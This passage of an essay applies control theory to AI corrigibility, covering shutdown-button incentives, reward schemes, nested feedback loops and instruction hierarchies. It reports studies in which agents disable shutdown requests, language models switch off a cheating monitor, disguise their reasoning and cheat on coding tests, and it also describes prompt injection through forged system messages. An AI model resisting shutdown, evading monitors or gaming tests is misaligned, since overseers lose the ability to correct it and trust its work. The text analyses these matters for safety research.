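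The agent also has an incentive to press its own button after bad luck. In an example from the same paper, the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected U_N without a press is then 10, which makes building the arm worth 10. The agent behaves as though pressing the button after bad news could prevent the news. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows agents to encourage their own shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, but this agent does so just because the coin landed tails.

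Later versions fix some of this. Carey and Everitt describe one from 2016, causal indifference, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that cannot be stopped, but no reason to keep the overseer informed. Holtman proves that, in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces, another version meets all the formal requirements Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. Holtman later described an agent that met every requirement but was still less corrigible than one would like, so the requirements may be incomplete.

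Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed an agent that compares only futures of the same length. It has no preference between a long future and a short one, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer life. Clark notes that the veto argument does not apply to such an agent, because the argument assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes.

#### Scoring actions as if no correction would come

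*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes what an agent receives credit for. Suppose an agent is crossing a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables these requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8. Forbidding refusal leaves the direct route worth only 5, so the agent takes the detour and disables the requests.

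Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it has no reason to take the detour. The method then scores each route as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, more than any alternative. The agent receives its whole score when it chooses an action and ignores future scores, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal.

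Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include keeping itself unchanged. The resulting agent accepts updates that arrive through an approved channel, and until one arrives it performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof allows the agent to look far ahead when it predicts how well an action will turn out, but the agent gives no weight to whether it will still be pursuing that goal later.

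One of Hudson's experiments comes close to testing disturbance rejection and correction together. A simulated agent faced two kinds of shutdown tile, one belonging to an approved channel and the other to an unapproved one. The agent was supposed to disable the unapproved kind and obey the approved kind. Agents trained with the transformed goal did this at a high rate, while agents trained in other ways, including some that earned extra reward for accepting shutdown, almost never did. In this small world, an agent could cancel interference and still accept correction because its objective treated the two channels differently.

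Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases. When Hudson's prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models accepted oversight but behaved no better. They still cheated about 90% of the time, so the overseer had to catch them. Because the goal was in the prompt, the experiment shows that models can follow such an instruction, but it doesn't show that training would give them the goal.

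The method discourages only those ways of blocking correction that have some downside for the agent. An agent may still block a correction by accident, or do great damage before anyone asks it to stop. An extended version of the method covers successors, but its proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents.

### Putting obedience first

Carey and Everitt start from the behavior they want rather than the incentives that might produce it. Their requirements for shutdown, which they call obedience, vigilance and caution, guarantee that a person can expect to end up no worse off than under a neutral baseline. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Stopping is at least as good as the baseline because the agent is cautious.

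The person can interrupt too often and still benefit. In the example with +10 and −10, someone who stops every bad action and half the good ones gains 3 on average. Caution is required because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that a vigilant person would never ask it to stop.

This guarantee depends largely on a human supervising the agent constantly and recognizing when continuing would do harm. Carey and Everitt add that the agent could still manipulate people in other ways. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. As long as the combined effect was good, a vigilant user would have no need to stop it. The guarantee also describes how an agent should behave without providing a way to train one to do so.

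Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to supply the missing objective with a weighted sum of five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the off-switch game with private information, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

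This agent does not weigh the person's judgment against its own, as the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does. It would defer to someone who errs 90% of the time, although in the earlier example deferring is worth 6 − 9 = −3 to that person. It would presumably also let the toddler control its off switch. Nayebi accepts that obeying people and benefiting them are separate properties, and assumes a vigilant overseer to prove that people benefit.

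A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. Its conditions turn out to exclude agents that plan far ahead. Let γ be the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step away relative to the same reward now, and let w be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible task reward. One of those margins is smaller than w. But M is greater than 4w, because the other three safety weights are all larger than w. The condition therefore requires

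w > 8wγ/(1 − γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that satisfies this gives a reward two steps away less than an eightieth of its present value. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with time. At such a discount, ten rounds multiply the effect of any learning error by more than 400 million. The theorem thus offers little assurance about the long-term planners that MIRI worries about, although a better proof might.

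Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will *ever* violate these rules. Testing for violations over a limited period is feasible.

### Can an agent keep itself correctable?

Paul Christiano defines corrigibility broadly, to include helping people stay in control. He suggests that a system need not be perfectly correctable at the start. If an agent wants what its overseer wants but knows only roughly what that is, it can still infer that the overseer would like its understanding to improve. It will therefore help to correct itself and will build successors that do the same. Christiano calls the range of imperfect designs that would improve in this way a basin of attraction. Max Harms similarly proposes an agent whose basic goal is to empower its overseer without manipulating them.

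In control terms, correctability would become the controlled variable. The agent would treat a broken shutdown button, a misinformed overseer or a successor without an off switch as a disturbance and act to fix it. The better it was at rejecting disturbances, the more reliably it would stay correctable. This reverses the strong form of the claim, because robustness would protect the overseer's influence.

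An agent that aims to stay correctable still needs the right idea of what being correctable means. Suppose it thinks this means that a particular red button works. If the overseer decides to replace the button with a spoken command, the agent may keep reinstalling the button, like Flint's builders putting back the walls. Soares and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs" uses valuable resources to check again and again that it can still shut down. Christiano's version would avoid such mistakes only if the agent understood that its idea of correctability was open to correction.

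*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, objects that an imperfect system will not reliably improve just because it is willing to. Developers can fix only the flaws that they or the AI notice. The essay compares them to shipbuilders who test a new cargo ship on a lake and must then promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling but provide little evidence about how the ship will fare in a storm, so the builders also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

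For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm might come after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. It might then discover desires it had never had a chance to act on, or stop endorsing habits that had kept its behavior acceptable. The AI cannot simply report these flaws in advance, because it too would be guessing about how it will change. Training makes the problem worse if it removes the visible symptom but leaves the cause. The development process is itself a feedback loop with tests as its sensor, so it cannot reduce flaws that the tests do not detect.

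One reply the essay considers is that developers could introduce the changes slowly and keep testing throughout, but an AI that had come to prefer being less corrigible might by then know how to pass the tests. Developers could also read the AI's written reasoning, but that would not reveal a desire the AI has not yet discovered. The essay accepts that better tools for examining a model's internals, and better theories of how training shapes behavior, would make success more likely, but it still judges the approach "near guaranteed to fail".

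That judgment comes from imagining, in detail, flaws that would escape every test and emerge later, then roughly estimating how many are plausible. The essay admits that this may overstate the danger, since an inventive person can think up many unlikely failures. The objection about missing information is stronger than the estimate built on it. An agent's willingness to accept correction helps only with errors that somebody finds, but a more capable agent might help find more of them than the essay suggests.

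## Where can sensitivity to correction be built in?

The most effective way to make a strong feedback loop sensitive to correction is to let the overseer set its reference. A designer can also weaken the loop's rejection of lasting disturbances, or of disturbances in certain directions of movement, but this lets disturbances through along with corrections. If corrections and disturbances arrive by the same route, the system needs a way to tell them apart, which is difficult when corrections are rare.

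These designs deal with how a correction affects the system once it arrives. A system that can foresee and block a correction also needs an objective that gives it no reason to block it.

### Nested loops

When engineers nest two feedback loops, the slow outer loop sets the reference for the fast inner one. An overseer can act as the outer loop by comparing the result with what they want and adjusting the reference.

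Suppose a homeowner changes the thermostat's setting once a day by the gap between the temperature they want and the temperature they find. A fraction T of each change reaches the room, so

new gap = old gap − T × old gap = S × old gap

Suppose the homeowner wants the room 5 degrees warmer than usual during a cold spell that would cool it by 10 degrees without feedback. With a loop gain of 99, the gap between the actual and desired temperatures is 5.1 degrees at first, 0.051 after one adjustment and about 0.0005 after two. With a loop gain of 1, the gap starts at 10 degrees, and the homeowner needs eight adjustments to bring it below 0.05. Strong disturbance rejection in the inner loop therefore reduces the number of corrections the overseer has to make.

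This assumes the room settles between adjustments. A homeowner who turns the dial again while the room is still warming up will overshoot, so the inner loop has to be faster than the person adjusting it. Power grids are arranged this way. Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems*, describe how the inertia of spinning generators immediately resists a sudden change, and then local controllers react. Slower central controls then restore the grid's frequency and set each generator's output.

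Nesting gives control to whoever holds the outermost loop, which may not be the overseer. In the humanoid robot that He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, studied, a neural network sends target positions to the joints 50 times a second, and a simple controller turns each joint's error into a torque. For a single joint, their formula for the overall stiffness comes to

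stiffness = inner stiffness × (1 − m)

where m is how far the network moves the target for each unit that somebody displaces the joint. If the inner stiffness is 100 and the network moves the target halfway along with the push, the joint has a stiffness of only 50. If the network moves the target the same distance the other way, the stiffness is 150. The outer loop can thus undo the inner loop's resistance or add to it. When a language model chooses a robot's targets, strong joint controllers serve the language model, and the overseer still needs a way to correct *that*.

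#### Developers as the outer loop

One proposal in AI safety would make developers the outer loop for a self-improving AI system. After each round of improvement, they would test the system for misalignment and then retrain it or alter its activations to bring it back toward the target. The system's values would not have to be exactly right at the start, because feedback would reduce the initial error.

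A toy calculation shows how far this might work. Suppose each round multiplies any deviation from the target by 1.5, and the developers remove 80% of the deviation they measure before each round. The deviation then shrinks to 0.3 times its size every round (1.5 × 0.2), so even a large initial error soon becomes negligible. But if the tests always miss 1 unit of deviation, the true deviation settles at about 1.7 units, whatever the starting point. If the developers also act on measurements that are one round old, the same 80% correction makes the deviation swing back and forth and grow. Removing only half of the measured deviation would prevent this, as would pausing the system after each round until the tests are complete, but neither would correct the deviation that the tests miss.

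In this proposal, the developers' feedback loop acts on the AI system's values as a thermostat acts on a room. A room doesn't counteract its thermostat, so the proposal calls for starting with a system that is already reasonably well aligned and accepts correction, and using feedback to preserve those properties.

The position paper *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) applies control theory to AI more broadly. It divides the control of AI into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behavior to public governance. A controller in each layer should guarantee its own performance well enough for the next layer up to treat it as a predictable component. If people find a misaligned objective in an upper layer, they correct it in a lower one, for example by changing the training data.

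This extends the case for nested loops, since reliable lower layers give the people above them more control. Perrier argues that it could also provide formal guarantees, whereas most current evidence about AI safety comes from testing particular models. But such guarantees need a mathematical description of each layer, and Perrier acknowledges that the layers for training and behavior have very many variables, only some of which are observable. The developers' loop has the same difficulty with its tests.

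### Letting the integrator leak

An overseer who cannot reach the reference might still be able to push on the controlled variable for a long time. Integral action cancels such a push completely because the controller's running total does not fade. If the designer makes the total leak away, some of the push remains. With a leak of 5% an hour, the equations for the heated room become

y′ = −y + u + w

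u′ = −0.25y − 0.05u

where y is again the room's temperature above its setting, u the controller's adjustment and w the outside push. When the loop has settled, both rates of change are zero. The second equation then gives u = −5y, and substituting this into the first gives y = w/6.

A portable heater worth 1 degree now keeps the room a sixth of a degree warmer for as long as it stays on. The leak makes a bigger difference when the push keeps growing. If the homeowner adds another 0.1 degrees of heating every hour, the room is about 17 degrees above its setting after 1,000 hours, compared with 0.4 degrees without the leak.

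Every other constant disturbance keeps a sixth of its effect too, so a cold spell worth 6 degrees cools the room by 1 degree. The dial also becomes less accurate, because for lasting influences the leaky loop behaves like an ordinary loop with a gain of 5. The table shows the tradeoff for different leaks:

| Leak per hour | Lasting effect of a 1-degree push | Lasting effect of turning the dial up 1 degree |
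|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A leak is therefore a poor choice for an overseer who has a working dial. Weitenberg and colleagues recommend one for power grids because, if each generator has its own integrator and their clocks differ even slightly, the integrators drive the grid toward slightly different frequencies and it never settles. The person and the machine at the sliding door had the same problem, since each pushed harder for as long as the other did. If both running totals had leaked by a tenth every second, the two forces would have leveled off at 100 newtons each.

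With the leak, the grid's lasting frequency error is

total power imbalance / (sum of D + sum of 1/K)

where D is each generator's damping and K its leak. The heated room is the simplest case, with D = 1 and 1/K = 5, which gives one sixth. Engineers can make the error as small as they like by reducing the leaks, but smaller leaks give less protection against disagreeing clocks. That protection is the reason for having a leak at all, and any extra influence for someone who pushes on the grid is a side effect.

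Separating corrections from disturbances by duration works better when their durations differ. For example, an aircraft's yaw damper, which reduces side-to-side swings of the nose, filters steady rotation out of its measurement. It therefore opposes swings that last a few seconds but not a turn that the pilot holds. It also would not oppose a steady turn caused by a fault. The method would fail for a house, because a cold winter lasts as long as a homeowner's change of mind.

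### Stiff in some directions, free in others

A system that controls several variables can reject disturbances strongly in some and weakly in others. For example, a controller for a camera on a boat could hold the camera level but let it turn freely from side to side. A sailor could then point it at another ship by hand, while the waves could not tip it toward the water.

He and Nakamura built this kind of selectivity into a humanoid robot. They set a limit on the robot's stiffness in each direction and penalized the neural network during training whenever the stiffness exceeded it. One setting caps the stiffness of the robot's center of mass at 200 newtons per meter horizontally and 20,000 vertically. At those limits, a steady push of 20 newtons would move the center of mass 10 centimeters horizontally but only 1 millimeter vertically.

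The hand's stiffness can exceed the ceiling. In a simulation, He and Nakamura pulled down on the robot's hand with 40 newtons. With a ceiling of 1,000 newtons per meter, the measured stiffness was about 1,000, but with a ceiling of 200 it was about 400. With the lower ceiling, the hand moved about 10 centimeters instead of the 20 or more that the ceiling implied. The lower ceiling still made the hand clearly softer, and it did not make the hand unsteady. When a 2.5-kilogram weight on a rope jerked the hand of a real robot, the soft hand settled in 1.2 seconds, half the time a conventionally trained one took.

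Making one part of a system yield can make other parts work harder. For example, He and Nakamura conclude that their robot was compliant partly because its legs worked harder. In simulated walking, the compliant setting used slightly more energy than the stiff one, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

The main weakness is that the designer has to know in advance which directions corrections will come from. A person could lead this robot sideways but could hardly lift it, and He and Nakamura's ceilings cannot yet change while the robot is running. SoftMimic, the imitation-trained controller with a stiffness setting, is more flexible in this respect. The robot also yields to accidental pushes in the free directions.

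The same idea could apply to a coding agent. Its developers could have it undo any change that breaks a security test but leave menu wording as the last person edited it. A colleague could then correct the wording and the agent wouldn't change it back, but it would also leave the colleague's typing errors in place. If the colleague deliberately relaxed a security rule, the agent would still undo the change.

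### Recognizing a correction by its form

A system can instead classify each push and yield only to those that look like corrections. The simplest test is the force of the push. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for systems that help a driver steer and control speed, requires that drivers be able to override or switch off the system at any time. Turning the steering wheel must override the steering assistance, and this must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms.

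UNECE treats the brake and accelerator pedals differently. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system gives up control of the speed and may not resume it until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the system gives way but later returns to the maximum speed already in force. Braking therefore works much like a stop command, while accelerating works like a temporary push that leaves the reference speed unchanged. The more cautious change lasts without further action from the driver.

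If the force threshold is too low, a knee that knocks the steering wheel will switch off the assistance, and if it is too high, a weak or injured driver may be unable to intervene. The regulation sets only an upper limit, so it protects mainly against a threshold that is too high. To keep drivers attentive, it also requires the car to monitor whether their hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. A manufacturer could presumably use the same sensors to check that a push on the wheel came from the driver.

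#### When corrections are rare

If most pushes are disturbances, even an accurate detector can be unreliable when it labels a push a correction. Suppose that 5% of the pushes a robot receives are corrections and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 2,000 pushes, 100 are corrections, and the detector labels 95 of them corrections on average. The other 1,900 are disturbances, and it wrongly labels 5% of those, also 95, as corrections. Half of the pushes it labels corrections are therefore disturbances.

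| Share of pushes that are corrections | Accepted pushes that are corrections, with a 95% accurate detector | With a 99% accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 50% | 84% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% |

Mistaking a bump for a correction does little harm if the robot only gives way for a moment. The harm could last if the robot learns from pushes, like the arm that Losey and colleagues built, and half of the pushes it learned from were bumps.

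Requiring a second test helps if the two tests make independent mistakes. With two such tests, each 95% accurate, 95% of the accepted pushes in the first example would be corrections, but the system would reject nearly 10% of genuine corrections, up from 5%. If someone is deliberately imitating the overseer, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a good imitation may pass both tests.

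### Robots that write their own interrupts

Robots increasingly combine a fast neural network that controls movement with a slower language model that decides what to do. The language model typically starts an action and waits for it to finish, so it can miss a person who steps in front of the robot. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write a short program, called a tripwire, that runs alongside each action. The program can use a small vision model to locate a person, combine that location with distance measurements, and stop the robot if, for example, the person comes within 30 centimeters. The language model then looks at the scene, chooses the next action and writes a new tripwire for it.

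This works because deciding to stop takes much less computation than deciding what to do next. On a real robot arm, a check took 0.24 seconds on average, while the language model took 4.3 seconds to choose its next step.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person got in the robot's way, moved objects, changed something such as a refrigerator door, or worked nearby. Any contact with the person counted as failure. The table gives results for the best of four movement networks:

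| Method | Completed the task without contact | Avoided contact |
|---|---|---|
| Language model waits for each action to finish | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| Language model rewrites its tripwires | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| Language model writes one tripwire and keeps it | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Fixed rule: hold still while a person is within 0.6 meters | 16.1% | 86.0% |

The last column covers only the 150 scenes that at least one of the main methods could solve with nobody in the kitchen. The fixed rule avoided contact most often, but mainly by keeping the robot still. It completed fewer than half as many tasks as the rewritten tripwires. A stop rule that anybody can trigger by standing nearby is safe and easy to understand, but it stops the robot far more often than necessary. On the real arm, the tripwire method succeeded in 25 of 40 trials in which a person interfered, compared with 5 of 40 for the method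 that waits.

These results show that a robot can notice people sooner, but not that it will accept their corrections. Chen and colleagues treat the person as a source of disturbances. If the person closes a refrigerator that the task requires to be open, the robot is supposed to reopen it or change its plan. Tripwires raised the success rate in scenes of this type from 28.6% to 40.5%. If the person had closed the door because they wanted it closed, some of the added successes would be cases where the robot overruled them.

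The language model also sets the conditions that interrupt it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a tripwire stops the robot at a spot that the person has just left, and the language model rewrites the tripwire to watch for something more specific. This makes the robot more efficient, but it also gives control over interruptions to the system that an overseer may need to interrupt. An overseer could keep a separate stop rule that the language model cannot edit and let it write the others. The simulated results somewhat overstate the method's performance because the simulation pauses while the models compute, but the trials on the real arm had no such pauses.

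### Ranking instructions by source

Language models receive instructions from several sources at once, and developers increasingly train them to rank the instructions by authority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranking that OpenAI uses. System messages from OpenAI come first, followed by messages from the application's developer, then messages from the user, and finally the output of tools such as a search engine.

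In the formal version, the model starts with all possible replies and goes through the sources of instructions from highest to lowest priority. At each source, it keeps only the replies that satisfy that source's instructions. If none of the remaining replies do, it ignores that source. Suppose the developer asks for replies under 100 words, the user asks for French, and a web page contains an instruction to write 500 words. The model should ignore the web page's instruction and reply in French in under 100 words.

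Sensitivity to correction can be built in by giving corrections their own input path, as a two-degree-of-freedom controller does for its reference signal. An instruction from the developer then changes the model's target, while the same words on a web page are a disturbance for the model to reject.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on messages that another model wrote to make it break higher-ranked instructions. Simple programs checked whether GPT-5-Mini had obeyed the right source. Its average score across 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% with this training, and its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

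The training had modest drawbacks. The trained model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a measure of how much users would like its style also fell. A model can do well on many such tests by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted a refusal as a failure. More troubling for oversight, the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Such a conflict would arise if OpenAI needed to correct a company that had built a product on its model.

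Adding ranks creates more conflicts to train for. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, from the platform's rules down to data and tool outputs, so ten pairs of sources could conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) instead trains models to work out how the instructions relate to each other before carrying out the task.

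#### How reliable is the ranking?

Models differ widely in how well they follow such a ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, with overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models upheld the system's instructions against the user in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's instructions against text from a tool in only 69.6%. Several models were better at refusing unauthorized actions than at ignoring planted instructions to change the language or facts of a reply. Warning models that tool outputs are untrustworthy helped only some of them.

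*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and reports that some favored the system message, some favored the user, and some were unaffected by which of the two an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user, but its activations predicted which instruction it would follow. Steering those activations raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. The model therefore represented the conflict internally even when it followed the wrong instruction. That experiment covered only four conflicts, all about things like formatting and style.

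Even a perfect ranking by source would not always identify corrections, because the same text can be information in one context and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a model that must not share project details outside its organization and reads an email. Depending on the context, the email is either information or an implied request to send the details.

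Ranking can also make a system ignore legitimate corrections. When a user's colleague leaves a note in a program explaining a deliberate change, a coding agent receives the note as tool output, which has the lowest rank. An agent that strictly rejects instructions from tools might ignore the note and undo the change. It would do better to treat the note as evidence of what the user wants, and to ask the user if the matter is important, but it would again have to judge whether the note is genuine.

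### Who else can use the entry point?

Making a system more sensitive to correction also makes it more sensitive to false corrections made by the same route, unless it can tell who is making them. Anyone who can use the overseer's entry point, or imitate the overseer well enough, gains the overseer's influence. With a loop gain of 99, an intruder at the dial gets 99% of any change they choose, just as the homeowner does. A leaky integrator preserves a sixth of a saboteur's push, and a robot that gives way when pushed also gives way to a stranger.

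Language models are especially vulnerable to forged instructions because real and forged instructions are both text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) find in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label, so they can treat untrusted text as authoritative when it imitates a trusted source. Guo and colleagues included fake system messages in their tests and found that their training made GPT-5-Mini more resistant to them. But a successful forgery is also more useful to an attacker when the model follows its ranking of sources more reliably, because the model will then reliably obey anyone it mistakes for its highest-ranked source.

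Requiring a password or cryptographic signature for corrections keeps out unauthorized people, but it can also keep out the overseer. The crew of China Airlines Flight 140 failed to cancel the wrong mode in time even without such a requirement. Requiring two people to approve every correction would block corrections if one of them were asleep.

Designers can reduce this conflict by protecting some kinds of correction more strictly than others. An impostor who can only stop a system usually does less harm than one who can give it a new goal, so designers can let many people stop the system but require authorization to change its goal. UNECE's rules on driver assistance take roughly this approach. The driver can switch off the assistance at any time, but manufacturers must guard against unauthorized changes to its software and hardware.

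Another safeguard limits what the system will do regardless of who instructs it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose a filter that changes an AI's next action if that action could eventually lead to serious harm. In their example, a chatbot is about to tell a child to fetch a bowl for heating food. The filter specifies a microwave-safe bowl, because the child might otherwise choose a metal one. Such a filter would restrain an impostor and the real overseer equally, so somebody must decide in advance which outcomes to rule out. Filters that assume the worst about people also tend to make a system overcautious, and Bajcsy and Fisac consider reducing this overcaution an open problem.

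A stop control that anyone can use also has drawbacks. A passerby could halt a delivery robot by standing in front of it, and for a machine like the X-29 aircraft, which crashes without its controller, an unlocked off switch would be more dangerous than no off switch.
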